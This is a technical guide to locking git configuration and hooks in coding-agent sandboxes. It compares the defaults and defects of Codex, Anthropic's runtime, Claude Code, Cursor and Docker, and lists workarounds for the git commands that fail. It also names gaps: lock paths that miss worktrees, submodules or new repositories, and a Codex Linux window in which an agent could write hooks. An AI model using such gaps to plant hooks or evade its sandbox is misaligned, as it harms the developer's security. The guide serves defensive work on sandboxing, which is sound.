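After running a command in the last column, the developer should restart a sandbox that relies on a private mount, because replacing .git/config from outside the sandbox removes that mount.

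### One session under each lock

In this example, an agent works in a fresh clone whose main branch is three commits behind the server. The project uses husky 9 and has one submodule, and a colleague has pushed a branch called new-lexer. The agent creates its own branch and then edits a file. It finishes each interrupted switch by running `git switch` again with the branch's name. The count doesn't include these reruns as separate commands.

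| Command | Whole-directory lock | Two-path lock |
|---|---|---|
| `git fetch` | clean | works |
| `git switch -c fix origin/main` | clean | part-way |
| `git add parser.js` | clean | works |
| `git commit -m "Fix parser"` | clean | works |
| `git push -u origin fix` | clean, because fix doesn't exist | part-way |
| `git switch new-lexer` | clean | part-way |
| `git submodule update --init` | clean | clean |
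| `npm install` | part-way | part-way |
| `git remote add alice URL` | clean | clean |
| `git rebase origin/main` | clean, because of the uncommitted edit | works |
| `git worktree add -b hotfix ../hotfix origin/main` | clean | part-way |
| `git branch -d fix` | clean, because fix doesn't exist | clean, "not fully merged" |
| **Commands that fail** | **12 of 12** | **8 of 12** |

Under a hooks-only lock none of the twelve fails, because husky 9 doesn't write to .git/hooks.

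The failed deletion at the end of the two-path session is an indirect effect of the lock. Before `git branch -d` deletes a branch, it checks that the branch's commits are also in its upstream branch or, if it has none, in the current branch. The agent has pushed fix, so the deletion would have succeeded if fix had an upstream branch. Without one, git compares fix with new-lexer, finds an extra commit and refuses. It suggests `git branch -D`, which skips the check. That would be safe here, but an agent that uses `-D` whenever `-d` fails will eventually delete work that exists nowhere else.

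If the agent ignores the failed switches and carries on, its commit goes on main, and the branch it pushes doesn't contain the fix. The rebase also fails, because the half-finished switch to new-lexer has left staged changes on main. Only `git fetch` and `git add` do what the agent intended, although `git commit`, `git push -u` and `npm install` also exit with status 0.

I would not read eight out of twelve as a typical failure rate.

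The session was designed to include many commands that write configuration. An agent that only edits, stages and commits on an existing branch would hit no failures under a two-path lock.

### How often agents run these commands

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often coding agents run `git push -u`, create branches from remote ones or initialize submodules, so nobody can give a general failure rate for a two-path lock. The rate probably varies a lot between teams, since some have the agent create and push its own branches while others prepare a branch first and push the result themselves.

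A team can measure its own use with Git's built-in tracing. If the environment variable GIT_TRACE2 contains the absolute path of a writable file, every git process that inherits it adds its command line, errors and exit status to that file:

```
export GIT_TRACE2=/tmp/git-trace.log
# run the agent's session, then:
grep ' start ' /tmp/git-trace.log
grep -cE 'could not (write|lock) config file' /tmp/git-trace.log
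```

The first `grep` lists the git commands, including those that tools such as husky start. The second counts refused configuration writes, and one command can produce several. The log records failures that end with exit status 0, which a count of failed commands would miss. The log can contain addresses and other command arguments, so it needs the same care as a shell history. Running an unlocked session first shows which commands the agent normally uses, before a failure makes it change its approach.

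## Which other files must be locked for the lock to mean anything?

Git can read settings and run hooks from several places besides .git/config and .git/hooks. A two-path lock covers the usual pair, but worktrees, submodules and included files add more, and in a worktree the pair is at a different path altogether. Every path added to a lock also blocks someone's legitimate write:

| Place | What git takes from it | What a lock there interferes with |
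|---|---|---|
| config.worktree, one per worktree | settings for that worktree, if `extensions.worktreeConfig` is on | `git config --worktree`; turning sparse checkout on or off |
| config and hooks of each submodule, typically under .git/modules | that submodule's settings and hooks | `git push -u` and `git remote add` inside the submodule; `git submodule sync` |
| files named by `include.path` | further settings | edits to those files; `git pull` and `git switch`, if git tracks them |
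| a hooks directory in the working tree, such as .husky | hooks, if `core.hooksPath` names it | `npm install` with husky; `git pull` and `git switch`, for tracked scripts |
| ~/.gitconfig and $XDG_CONFIG_HOME/git/config | the user's settings for all repositories | `git config --global`, `git lfs install`, `git maintenance register` |
| repositories created later, or under another directory name | their own settings and hooks | `git init`, `git clone` and any tool that runs them |

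### In a worktree, .git is only a pointer

Suppose the main copy of a project is in /home/dev/project and a developer runs `git worktree add ../hotfix` there. The new directory gets a .git file instead of a .git directory, and git follows it in two steps:

1. The file /home/dev/hotfix/.git contains the line `gitdir: /home/dev/project/.git/worktrees/hotfix`. That directory holds the worktree's own HEAD and index.
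2. A file in that directory, commondir, contains `../..`, which leads back to /home/dev/project/.git. Git takes the objects, branches, settings and hooks from there.

The first directory is called `$GIT_DIR` and the second `$GIT_COMMON_DIR`. According to Git's manual page on repository layout, Git ignores any config file or hooks directory in the first and uses those in the second.

A rule for /home/dev/hotfix/.git/config therefore names a path that can't exist. Bubblewrap stops with an error if it has to mount such a path, so the developer finds out about the problem. Seatbelt accepts the rule, but it matches nothing.

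If the agent may write only below /home/dev/hotfix, it can't change the shared configuration, but it can't stage or commit either, because the index and objects are also in the shared directory. To allow commits, the sandbox has to permit writes to /home/dev/project/.git, which includes config and hooks unless another rule excludes them.

clash, a program that enforces permission policies for coding agents, looks up both directories so that it can grant access to them. Its code reads the `gitdir:` line, then commondir, and resolves symbolic links because Seatbelt needs real paths. In version 0.7.1 the lookup handles only worktrees. A submodule has a .git file too, but its repository normally has no commondir file, so the lookup fails and clash gets no paths from it.

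### Asking git for the real location

The manual page for `git worktree`, Git (2025), advises against assuming which of the two directories a file belongs to. It recommends `git rev-parse --git-path`, which prints the location git would use:

```
cd /home/dev/hotfix
git rev-parse --path-format=absolute \
  --git-path config --git-path config.worktree --git-path hooks
```

For the example above, the output is:

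```
/home/dev/project/.git/config
/home/dev/project/.git/worktrees/hotfix/config.worktree
/home/dev/project/.git/hooks
```

The `--path-format` option needs Git 2.31 or later. According to the `git rev-parse` manual, `--git-path` accounts for environment variables that relocate parts of a repository. `--git-path` also follows `core.hooksPath`, so in a project with husky the last line gives the path to `.husky/_` in the worktree. Appending `/hooks` to the output of `git rev-parse --git-common-dir` gives the default hooks directory as well.

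Hook installers need the same lookup. *fix* (2026) changes a project's setup script that had skipped installing lefthook's hooks in worktrees. The worktrees relied on links made earlier from the main copy, and those links broke when their targets disappeared. The new script runs `git rev-parse --git-path hooks` to find the directory, so one installation from any worktree serves all of them.

The same sharing lets one read-only mount over /home/dev/project/.git/config cover every worktree, including those the agent creates later. But a configuration write from any unlocked worktree replaces the shared file and removes that mount. A developer who runs several worktrees side by side has more chances to remove the mount by accident.

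The .git file and commondir belong in the lock too, since they decide which configuration git reads. `git worktree repair` may need to rewrite the first, and `git worktree remove` deletes both. (The similarly named `git worktree lock` has a different purpose. It stops git from cleaning up the records of a worktree on, say, a removable disk, and makes no configuration read-only.)

### Settings for one worktree

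When `extensions.worktreeConfig` is on, settings in `config.worktree` override those in the shared config file, so locking only the shared file leaves all its settings open to override. The main worktree's `config.worktree` is in `.git`, and each linked worktree has its own under `.git/worktrees`.

Git ignores config.worktree when the extension is off, and a lock on .git/config stops anyone from turning the extension on there. A repository that has never used sparse checkouts or separate worktree settings therefore usually needs no extra rule. `git config --worktree` doesn't need one either, because it writes to .git/config when the extension is off.

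When the extension is on, the recommended place for sparse checkout settings is config.worktree, according to the message of the Git commit that documented the extension. Locking config.worktree stops an agent from turning sparse checkout on or off. The agent can normally still choose different directories, because git keeps that list in info/sparse-checkout.

Locking all of .git/worktrees would be simpler to write, but it would also lock each linked worktree's HEAD and index, so nobody could commit there.

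### Submodules

According to Git's manual page on submodules, a submodule's own configuration takes precedence over the outer repository's for submodule operations, and running `git status` in the outer repository also runs it inside the submodule. These settings therefore matter even to a developer who never enters that directory.

The directory under .git/modules takes the submodule's name, which can contain slashes. For the submodule lib/lexer, the files are .git/modules/lib/lexer/config and .git/modules/lib/lexer/hooks, and a rule that expects one level below modules misses them. Submodules from older versions of git can instead have a complete .git directory inside their own working tree. This command prints the real locations for all submodules that are checked out, including nested ones:

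```
git submodule --quiet foreach --recursive '
  git rev-parse --path-format=absolute --git-path config --git-path hooks'
```

It skips submodules that someone has deinitialized or deleted. Git keeps their repositories, including their settings and hooks, under .git/modules so that it can check out old commits without downloading them again.

A newer option, `extensions.submodulePathConfig`, makes it even less safe to compute these paths by hand. When it is on, `submodule.NAME.gitdir` specifies where a submodule's repository is. A documentation patch on the Git mailing list describes this setting as the single source of truth. Its developer, Adrian Ratiu, wrote in the list's *submodule* (2025) thread that everyone should read the setting and not worry about how git computes the path.

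The extension also adds a legitimate write to .git/config. In Git's test for it, `git submodule add` records the new key. Each existing submodule needs one `git config` command, which has to be run before the lock is applied.

Locking each submodule's config and hooks causes the same failures in every submodule where the agent works. For example, `git switch -c fix origin/main` stops part-way inside lib/lexer. `git submodule sync` also fails. Agents that only build against a submodule will rarely run into these failures. Locking the whole modules directory also stops `git submodule update` from moving a submodule to a new commit.

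### Included files

A line such as `path = ../.gitconfig` in an `include` section makes git insert another file's settings at that point. According to git's configuration manual, a relative path starts from the directory of the file containing the line. In .git/config, `../.gitconfig` is therefore a file at the top of the working tree, which the team may track and share.

An `includeIf` section does this only under a condition, such as the repository's location, the current branch or the address of a remote. A commit to Git's configuration code added a condition that matches the worktree's path. The included files can therefore change when the agent switches branches. To find them all, list the directives instead of the settings currently in effect:

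```
git config get --all --show-names --regexp '^include'
```

Few git commands write to these files, so locking them mainly causes problems when they are tracked. If a colleague changes the shared .gitconfig, the next `git pull` has to replace it. If the file is locked, git reports an error and may leave the update incomplete. A team can avoid this by moving the included file out of the working tree, to a place the agent can't write. Pulls then no longer bring in colleagues' changes to the settings, which also prevents anyone from changing another developer's git settings just by committing a file.

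### Hooks in the working tree

Adding .husky/_, which holds husky's generated starter scripts, to the two-path lock causes no additional failures, because husky already stops before writing there when .git/config is locked. Locking only .husky/_ would make `npm install` fail.

The team's tracked scripts in .husky are harder to lock. Branches can contain different versions, so a lock on .husky interferes with `git switch` and `git pull`, just as a lock on a tracked configuration file does. It also doesn't protect the code that the scripts run. For example, a typical pre-commit script calls `npm test`, which is defined in package.json. Since `git diff` shows changes to both the scripts and package.json, it seems better to lock .husky/_ and review the rest like any other code.

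Locking a configuration file also doesn't protect the programs it names. If the file contains `command = ~/bin/leak-detector`, the lock prevents changes to that line but not to the leak-detector program.

### The user's own files

A sandbox that limits writes to the project directory already protects ~/.gitconfig. Locking that file matters only when the agent can write to the home directory, as it often can inside a container. If the container has its own home directory and nobody uses it afterwards, the lock achieves little. If the home directory is the developer's, a setting added to ~/.gitconfig could affect every repository on the machine, so the case for locking it is stronger than for any single .git/config.

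The lock also has to cover any files and hooks directories specified in the global configuration. It mainly disrupts setup commands such as `git lfs install` and `git maintenance register`, which can usually be run once before the session.

### Repositories that don't exist yet

Every `git init` and `git clone` creates another config file and usually another hooks directory. Some sandboxes scan for nested repositories when they start, but that scan can't find repositories the agent creates later. A read-only mount can't cover them in advance either, because a path has to exist before it can be mounted.

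Directory names vary as well. A bare repository, which has no working tree, typically has config and hooks directly inside a directory such as project.git. Developers can also use `git init --separate-git-dir` to put a repository's data in a directory with any name.

A sandbox could block the creation of every `.git/config` file, and Seatbelt rules can match that pattern. But `git clone` would then fail everywhere, as would test suites that create temporary repositories and package managers that fetch dependencies through git. The rule would also miss repositories whose git directory isn't named `.git`. This is the only row of the table where a wider lock doesn't seem worthwhile for most projects.

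### Locking by resolved location

Locks on fixed paths have proved incomplete in practice. One fix is to find the real locations before each session and lock those. A launcher outside the sandbox runs the `git rev-parse` commands above, adds the included files and the pointer files, and passes the resulting paths to bubblewrap or Seatbelt. It must run before the agent starts, because the paths depend on files that the agent might otherwise change.

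For a repository without submodules or includes, this lookup produces a short list, and locking those files breaks almost nothing beyond what the two-path lock already breaks. Each submodule adds to the list, and each addition blocks a few more commands. The list covers only what existed at the time of the lookup, so it omits repositories added later.

### Not trusting the repository's settings

The alternative is to let the agent write any settings it likes and prevent git from acting on them outside the sandbox. Git can't skip .git/config entirely, because it needs the format version and remotes stored there. The protected configuration rule makes git ignore only a few of the repository's settings. Glen Choo introduced the rule for `uploadpack.packObjectsHook` alone and wrote in the commit message that `safe.directory` would follow.

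By default, git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, and `safe.directory` lists the exceptions. If an agent has its own user account, git in the developer's terminal stops before running hooks from a repository the agent owns. The check doesn't help if the agent runs as the developer. Adding the directory to `safe.directory` removes both the error and the protection. A related setting, `safe.bareRepository`, can make git ignore bare repositories unless the user names one explicitly, but this breaks tools that change into such a directory and run git there.

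Git's main manual page recommends cloning a .git directory from an untrusted source with `git clone --no-local` and working in the clone. Cloning copies the commits but not the settings or hooks. Developers who keep using the original directory can override individual settings each time they run git, but they have to know which ones to override.

This approach shifts the extra work from the agent to the developer. All the agent's git commands work, including `git clone` and `git submodule update --init`, but the developer's clean copy needs its own remotes, upstream branches and hook installation. Instead of a complete list of the files git might read, which locking requires, distrust requires a complete list of the programs that might run git in the agent's directory, including the editor and a shell prompt that shows the current branch. The list of programs is probably easier to keep complete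 for a project with many submodules or an agent that often clones other repositories.

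## What do coding-agent sandboxes lock today, and what has gone wrong?

OpenAI's Codex makes all of .git read-only by default. Anthropic's sandboxes lock .git/config and .git/hooks and leave the rest of .git writable. Cursor locks at least .git/hooks, and Docker Sandboxes lock nothing in .git when the agent works directly on the developer's files. An agent that can commit in one of these products may therefore be unable to commit in another, even on the same machine and in the same repository.

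| Product | .git/config | .git/hooks | Rest of .git | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, `workspace-write` mode | locked | locked | locked | documentation, May and July 2026 |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | locked, unless `allowGitConfig` is on | locked | writable | documentation, autumn 2026 |
| Claude Code's shell sandbox, once turned on | locked | locked | writable | documentation, October 2026 |
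| Cursor | unclear | locked | unclear | a staff reply about version 3.10.20 |
| Docker Sandboxes, direct mode | writable | writable | writable | documentation, autumn 2026 |

These defaults change quickly. OpenAI changed what Codex protects on Linux at least four times between January and April 2026.

### How Codex came to lock the whole directory

Codex first protected .git on macOS, in August 2025. The change in *feat* made .git read-only if it was a directory directly inside a writable root (a directory the agent may change). It did not yet protect the .git file of a worktree.

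A test in the same change confirms that .git stays writable if the writable root is the folder above the repository. According to a comment there, Codex doesn't search subfolders for repositories because someone who starts it outside a repository has already accepted the risk of working without git as a backup. This reasoning addresses lost work, but not the risk that an agent can use a writable hooks directory to leave behind a program that later runs with the developer's permissions.

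.git stayed writable for longer on Linux than on macOS. When OpenAI added Codex's settings directory, .codex, to the read-only rule, the rule protected both paths only on macOS, according to the change note.

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI added the read-only Linux mounts from *codex-linux-sandbox*. They covered .git, whether it was a directory or a file, and the directory that a .git file points to. Later that day, OpenAI (2026) corrected how the sandbox mapped user and group IDs. It removed the mounts the next morning, about 25 hours after adding them. According to a second note in *codex-linux-sandbox*, which gives no reason for the removal, file restrictions then depended on Landlock alone again. Landlock can't exclude .git from a writable project, so .git became writable again.

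An advisory about the missing mounts from the security company Aikido (2026) lists Codex 0.1.0 to 0.80.0 as affected and 0.81.0 as fixed. Given the removal on 15 January, later versions may not have been fixed. OpenAI's *linux sandbox*, as of March 2026, describes the older default as Landlock with "mount protections", so OpenAI may have restored some mounts between those dates. Developers who ran Codex on Linux before version 0.115 have good reason to check .git/hooks and .git/config once in the repositories where they used it.

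Version 0.115 made bubblewrap the default on Linux. OpenAI merged that change on 11 March 2026. Bubblewrap makes the project writable and then mounts .git read-only on top of it.

### When there is no .git yet

The last change, on 27 April 2026, concerns folders without a .git. Seatbelt can forbid writes to a path that doesn't exist, so Codex on macOS blocks .git whether or not it exists. Bubblewrap needs a file or directory to mount over. According to OpenAI, mounting /dev/null over a missing .git can leave a placeholder on the developer's disk, which changes how git looks for a repository.

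If a developer starts Codex in packages/app, a subfolder of a large repository, git normally searches upwards from there until it finds the repository's .git. An empty file called packages/app/.git would end that search early with an error. Codex on Linux therefore no longer protects a missing .git, though it still protects a missing .codex.

As a result, `git init` in such a folder fails on macOS and succeeds on Linux. Codex appears to build its sandbox separately for each command, so the new .git should be locked when the next command runs. On Linux, an agent could then run `git init && git add . && git commit -m "Start"` as one command but not as three. It could also write hooks into the new repository in that first command. The gap is narrow because Codex recommends its read-only mode for folders without version control. But the packages/app folder is inside a repository, so Codex doesn't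 recommend that mode there if it recognizes the outer repository.

### The present rule in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026, `workspace-write` mode, which Codex recommends for version-controlled folders, makes .git read-only. If .git is a file, the directory it points to is also read-only. The rule covers everything below either path, including submodule repositories kept under .git/modules. It applies only to a .git directly inside a writable root, so it may not protect repositories when someone opens the folder above them.

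OpenAI is also testing permission profiles, a newer way to set these limits. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, a custom profile that extends the built-in `:workspace` profile keeps .git read-only:

```toml
[permissions.project-edit]
extends = ":workspace"
```

Some of the other examples there start from scratch, make the whole project writable with `"." = "write"`, and include no rule for .git. OpenAI advises extending a built-in profile to keep its protections, which suggests that these examples lose them. Someone who copies one to block network access may unlock .git without noticing.

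The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the Codex sandbox, which makes the .git lock easy to check. If the lock works, `touch .git/probe` fails and `touch probe` succeeds. If both fail, the profile doesn't allow writes to the project, so the test doesn't show whether .git has its own lock.

### Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, also publishes a separate sandbox runtime that can wrap any program. The runtime, still labeled a beta research preview, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, it blocks writes to .git/hooks at the top level of the project, and to .git/config there unless the user sets `filesystem.allowGitConfig` to true.

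Once the user has made the project writable, the default settings lock both `.git/config` and `.git/hooks`, which causes some git operations to fail. Turning on `allowGitConfig` prevents those failures, but it leaves only `.git/hooks` locked, which is weaker protection.

The runtime applies its rules at different times on different systems:

- On macOS, it checks each write as it happens. The rules also cover nested repositories, including those that the agent creates during the session.
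- On Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows), it makes its list once, at launch. The list covers the top of the project reliably, plus any nested repositories that a shallow search finds. It misses everything created afterwards.

### Running git init or git clone inside a project

Take an agent that runs `git clone https://example.com/team/lexer.git vendor/lexer` in the middle of a session.

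On macOS, when git clones into vendor/lexer, it creates vendor/lexer/.git and then tries to copy its sample hooks there. The runtime blocks the new hooks directory, so the clone fails before it downloads anything. Adding `--template=` stops git from copying the sample hooks, but git then fails to write the new repository's config file. The clone should work only with both `--template=` and `allowGitConfig`. `git init` has the same problem.

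On Linux the clone succeeds, but the new repository's config and hooks stay writable for the rest of the session. Restarting the runtime locks them if the search goes deep enough to find the repository, but anything the agent has already written to them remains.

Neither result is ideal. The macOS behaviour is safer and breaks a fairly common command, while on Linux the developer has to remember a check. Anthropic recommends reviewing everything that an unattended session created on Linux. This command, run at the top of the project, lists the nested repositories:

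```
find . -path ./.git -prune -o -name .git -print
```

It doesn't find bare repositories or ones whose data is in a directory with another name.

### Does Claude Code's own sandbox have the same defaults?

Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands is based on the same runtime. It locks hooks and config inside .git in the working directory, but Anthropic says it differs from the separate runtime in several ways.

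Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A developer turns it on with `/sandbox` or in a settings file. If bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is set to make it stop.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules, so the sandbox alone doesn't prevent them from changing .git/config. Running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime applies the same lock to those tools.

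The built-in sandbox has no way to exempt individual protected paths. Adding .git/config to the list of writable paths does not unlock it. The only setting that lifts the lock, `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, turns off every file restriction. The built-in sandbox is therefore stricter than the runtime for someone who only wants `git push -u` to work.

If the agent works in a linked worktree, the sandbox lets it write to the main repository's .git, except for hooks and config, so that it can commit.

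The documented protection covers only the working directory, not nested repositories. On macOS, the underlying runtime checks writes as they happen, so it may also protect nested repositories, but relying on that would be unwise.

The sandbox also guards against some changes outside .git. It blocks a .gitconfig file at the top of the project, where some teams keep shared settings that .git/config includes. It also prevents the agent from turning the working directory into a bare repository, which git would recognize by a HEAD file and objects and refs directories. On Linux, if any of these appears at the top level while a sandboxed command is running, the sandbox deletes it.

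### Cursor and Docker

Cursor's default is harder to establish, partly because the evidence comes from staff replies on a forum, which are weaker evidence than a manual. In *Shell/terminal sandbox fails to start on WSL2*, which concerns version 3.10.20, a staff member confirmed that the sandbox mounts .git/hooks read-only as a protection step but didn't mention .git/config. In an earlier thread about version 2.2.43 on macOS, *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache*, staff described a wider rule that blocked every file whose name begins with .git. Cursor may have narrowed its rule between these versions, or may use different rules on the two systems.

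Docker Sandboxes run the agent in a small virtual machine, which in direct mode shares the developer's working tree. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* says that both the developer and the agent can use git there, and it mentions no lock on any part of .git. The virtual machine protects the rest of the developer's computer, but any hook or setting the agent writes ends up in the developer's repository.

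Leaving `.git/hooks` writable can cause trouble even with a well-behaved agent. If the agent runs `pre-commit install` inside a virtual machine, the hook points to the virtual machine's Python, and the developer's next commit on the host may fail.

A worktree has the opposite problem in Docker. If a developer mounts only the worktree's directory, the .git file inside it points to a path that isn't available in the virtual machine. The agent can edit files but can't run `git status`. Docker recommends this arrangement only to developers who are happy to do all the git work themselves.

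### What a working lock costs

Some complaints are about sandboxes that are working as intended. For example, Codex needs approval before it can commit. *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access*, a user's post, reports that this pushed him towards running git by hand, approving similar requests repeatedly, or giving Codex broader permissions than he wanted. The last outcome is the worst, because users who switch off the sandbox to avoid a lock lose the protection it provided.

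In Claude Code, `git merge` and `git checkout` can fail when git has to replace a file that the sandbox protects. The error reads "unable to unlink old" followed by the file name. A team that tracks `.gitconfig` or files in `.claude/skills` or `.vscode`, for instance, will see it whenever a merge brings in a colleague's change to one of those files. Running the merge outside the sandbox avoids the error.

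The protection against bare repositories can interfere with ordinary builds. If a build writes compiled files to a new top-level directory called `objects`, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux deletes that directory, and the build may then fail with an error about missing files. Giving the output directory another name avoids this.

### Defects in applying a lock

In other failures, the sandbox blocks something harmless or doesn't start at all, with no security benefit. Forum reports are good evidence that a defect like this exists on at least one machine, but they don't show how many users it affects.

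A user running Cursor 3.10.20 (built in July 2026) on WSL2 reported that every sandboxed command failed, even `echo OK`. Cursor couldn't mount .git/hooks read-only and gave the error "No such file or directory", although the directory existed, belonged to the user and wasn't a symbolic link. This happened only in chats that began in Ask mode. Switching those chats to Agent mode didn't help, but new chats in Agent mode worked.

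The user suspected that Cursor worked out its mounts once, at the start of a chat, and never updated them. Staff confirmed a bug, said the difference between modes was a useful clue, and suggested running commands without the sandbox until they fixed the bug. The user preferred to keep the sandbox and start every chat in Agent mode, and the thread ends without a fix.

Cursor had a different problem with worktrees. In *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree*, a user of version 2.6.12 on Linux reported in March 2026 that even `git log` failed. Inside the sandbox, the worktree's .git file appeared as an empty, unreadable file owned by root. No git command could work in the worktree without that file, so giving the sandbox access to the main repository wouldn't have helped. A lock only needs to stop writes, so the blocked reads were a defect rather than a necessary consequence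 of locking. Cursor staff filed the report and knew of no workaround except turning the sandbox off.

Two reports involve uv, a Python package manager that puts marker files in its cache so that git ignores the contents. On macOS, Cursor 2.2.43 stopped `uv run` with "Operation not permitted" when uv opened the `.gitignore` file in its cache. Even `uv run python --version` failed. The user tried deleting the file, moving the cache into the project and adding an exception that staff suggested, but none of these helped.

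Staff also suggested letting the command run outside the sandbox without approval. The user objected that `uv run` can start any program, and staff agreed that this would be unsafe and accepted the report as a bug. The forum automatically closed the thread 22 days after the last reply, without a fix.

The second report, *Antigravity sandbox blocks uv cache sentinel `.git`, causing `uv run` failures*, concerns Google's code editor for working with agents, where uv failed on marker files named `.git`. The user gave no version number but said the same command worked in Claude Code. Nobody from Google replied in the thread.

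Cursor's rule against writing .gitignore files is harder to defend than the rule against writing files called .git anywhere. A .gitignore file only lists files for git to ignore and can't make it run a program, so blocking it gains nothing here. A file called .git can point git to another repository with its own settings and hooks, so blocking it has some purpose. But it would make more sense to block it only in places where the developer might run git, which normally don't include a package cache.

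OpenAI has fixed several defects that appeared after Codex moved to bubblewrap. On some Ubuntu systems, commands failed with "setting up uid map: Permission denied". Ubuntu's security rules allow /usr/bin/bwrap to create user namespaces, but Codex was using its own copy. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI made Codex prefer the system's copy. Some older Linux systems have a version of bubblewrap that lacks an option Codex needed, so about a week later OpenAI added a way to run without that option. Opening a project through a symbolic link also caused failures until OpenAI fixed the problem on 10 April.

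WSL1, the older Linux environment for Windows, can't create user namespaces. Codex supported WSL1 up to version 0.114 and now stops with a clear message instead of bubblewrap's own error.

Claude Code on Linux has a leftover-file problem similar to the one OpenAI avoided in the case where .git is missing. To protect a settings file that doesn't exist yet, the sandbox creates an empty read-only placeholder while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If the session is killed before the placeholder is removed, the file stays, and Claude Code can no longer save settings at that path. Since version 2.1.257, `claude doctor` lists these files so the user can delete them.

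| Product and version | System | Symptom | Kind of problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, `workspace-write` mode | all | commits need approval | cost | intended |
| Claude Code | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | merges can't replace protected files | cost | run the merge outside the sandbox |
| Cursor 2.2.43 | macOS | `uv run` fails at .gitignore | defect: rule too broad | bug accepted, thread closed without a fix |
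| Antigravity, version not given | not given | `uv run` fails at .git markers | cost of matching names everywhere | no reply from Google |
| Cursor 2.6.12 | Linux | no git command works in a worktree | defect: reads blocked | filed; only workaround is no sandbox |
| Cursor 3.10.20 | WSL2 | no sandboxed command runs | defect: mount fails | bug accepted, no fix in the thread |
| Codex 0.115.0 | Ubuntu with restricted user namespaces | no sandboxed command runs | defect: sandbox can't start | repaired 17 March 2026 |
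| Claude Code | Linux, WSL2 | leftover placeholders block settings | defect: incomplete cleanup | `claude doctor` lists them since 2.1.257 |

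## How can work go on while the files stay locked?

Most commands that fail under a two-path lock need only a line or two in .git/config. A developer can write those lines before the session, or the agent can use commands that don't need them. Git can also take the settings from the command line, or a trusted program outside the sandbox can write them. Alternatively, the agent can work in a separate clone whose settings it may change. The examples below use the same project as before, with husky 9, a submodule at lib/lexer and a colleague called Alice.

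### Make the writes before the session

If the developer knows roughly what the task involves, a short script can make the usual writes before the lock is in place:

```
git remote add alice https://example.com/alice/project.git
git fetch --all
git submodule update --init --recursive
npm ci --ignore-scripts && npx husky
git switch --no-track -c fix origin/main
git config set branch.fix.remote origin
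git config set branch.fix.merge refs/heads/fix
```

The last two lines record an upstream branch that doesn't exist on the server yet. `git branch --set-upstream-to` would fail here, but `git config` doesn't check whether the branch exists. The agent can then run a plain `git push`, which creates the branch. Until that first push, `git status` reports that the upstream branch is gone.

The fourth line uses `--ignore-scripts` because this script runs outside the sandbox, where a plain `npm ci` would run the install scripts of all the project's packages with the developer's full rights. `npx husky` then sets up only the hooks. If some packages need their install scripts, the agent can run `npm rebuild` inside the sandbox.

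The script must finish before a sandbox with a private mount starts, because a later write from outside would remove the mount.

Docker describes a similar division of work for direct mode. The developer creates the branch, the agent edits the files, and the developer reviews, commits and runs `git push -u` on the host. The agent therefore runs almost no git commands that could fail.

Preparation restores normal behaviour for everything the developer thought of. It doesn't help when the agent picks its own branch name, needs a second colleague's repository or checks out an older branch that lists another submodule.

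### Use commands that need no write

Many of the failing commands have a longer form that leaves the configuration alone:

| Usual command | Replacement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `git switch -c fix origin/main` | `git switch --no-track -c fix origin/main` | the upstream branch |
| `git switch parser-fix`, so far only on origin | `git switch --no-track -c parser-fix origin/parser-fix` | the upstream branch |
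| `git worktree add -b hotfix ../hotfix origin/main` | the same command with `--no-track` | the upstream branch |
| `git push -u origin fix` | `git push origin fix` | the upstream branch |
| `git pull` | `git pull origin fix` | nothing |
| `git remote add alice URL`, then `git fetch alice` | `git fetch URL '+refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/alice/*'` | a short name for later fetches |
| `git commit` with pre-commit's hook | `pre-commit run && git commit` | a check that starts by itself |
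| `npm install` | `HUSKY=0 npm install` | husky's setup, if it hasn't run before |

The replacement for `git remote add` stores Alice's branches under the same names a real remote would use. The agent can compare with `alice/parser-fix` or start a branch from it, and has to give the address again only when it next fetches.

`pre-commit run` checks the staged files. If a check fails or changes a file, the command exits with an error and the `&&` prevents the commit. For husky, `PATH="node_modules/.bin:$PATH" sh -e .husky/pre-commit` runs the team's script directly. Both commands run the checks, but neither guarantees that they run at every commit.

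It's best to set `HUSKY=0` for the install command alone, so that hooks husky installed before the lock keep running.

An agent won't choose these forms unless someone tells it to, because the shorter ones are far more common. The project's instruction file for agents is a good place for this:

```
The git configuration is read-only in this repository.
Create branches with: git switch --no-track -c NAME START
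Push with: git push origin NAME
Do not use git push -u.
```

Git's error message for a bare `git push` recommends `--set-upstream`. *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* argues that this error is better than a push to the wrong branch. But if `.git/config` is locked, an agent that follows the recommendation will run a command that needs to write to the locked file.

### Supply settings for one command

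Git's temporary `-c` option can fill in for lines that the lock kept out of the file. For example, the agent can initialize and clone the submodule in one step:

```
git -c submodule.lib/lexer.url=https://example.com/team/lexer.git \
    submodule update lib/lexer
```

Git treats the submodule as initialized because it has an address. It then clones the submodule into .git/modules, which the two-path lock leaves writable. The next `git submodule update` needs the same option.

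The option can also restore the safety check in `git branch -d`. These settings tell git to compare the branch with its pushed copy instead of the current branch:

```
git -c branch.fix.remote=origin -c branch.fix.merge=refs/heads/fix \
    branch -d fix
```

Git still prints its harmless warning about the configuration file, but this is much safer than `-D`.

Some settings are lists, and `-c` adds to a list without replacing it. According to Git's configuration manual, when a remote has several addresses, git fetches from the first and pushes to all of them. A new `remote.origin.url` on the command line therefore doesn't change where a fetch goes, and a push goes to both places. An empty value clears the list first:

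```
git -c remote.origin.url= \
    -c remote.origin.url=https://mirror.example.com/team/project.git \
    fetch origin
```

Other users on the machine may be able to list running processes and see values passed with `-c`. For a password or token, Git's `--config-env` option takes the name of an environment variable and reads the value from that variable.

### Supply settings for a whole session

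Environment variables save the agent from having to remember any options. GIT_CONFIG_COUNT gives the number of settings, and numbered pairs, counted from zero, give their names and values:

```
export GIT_CONFIG_COUNT=4
export GIT_CONFIG_KEY_0=branch.autoSetupMerge GIT_CONFIG_VALUE_0=false
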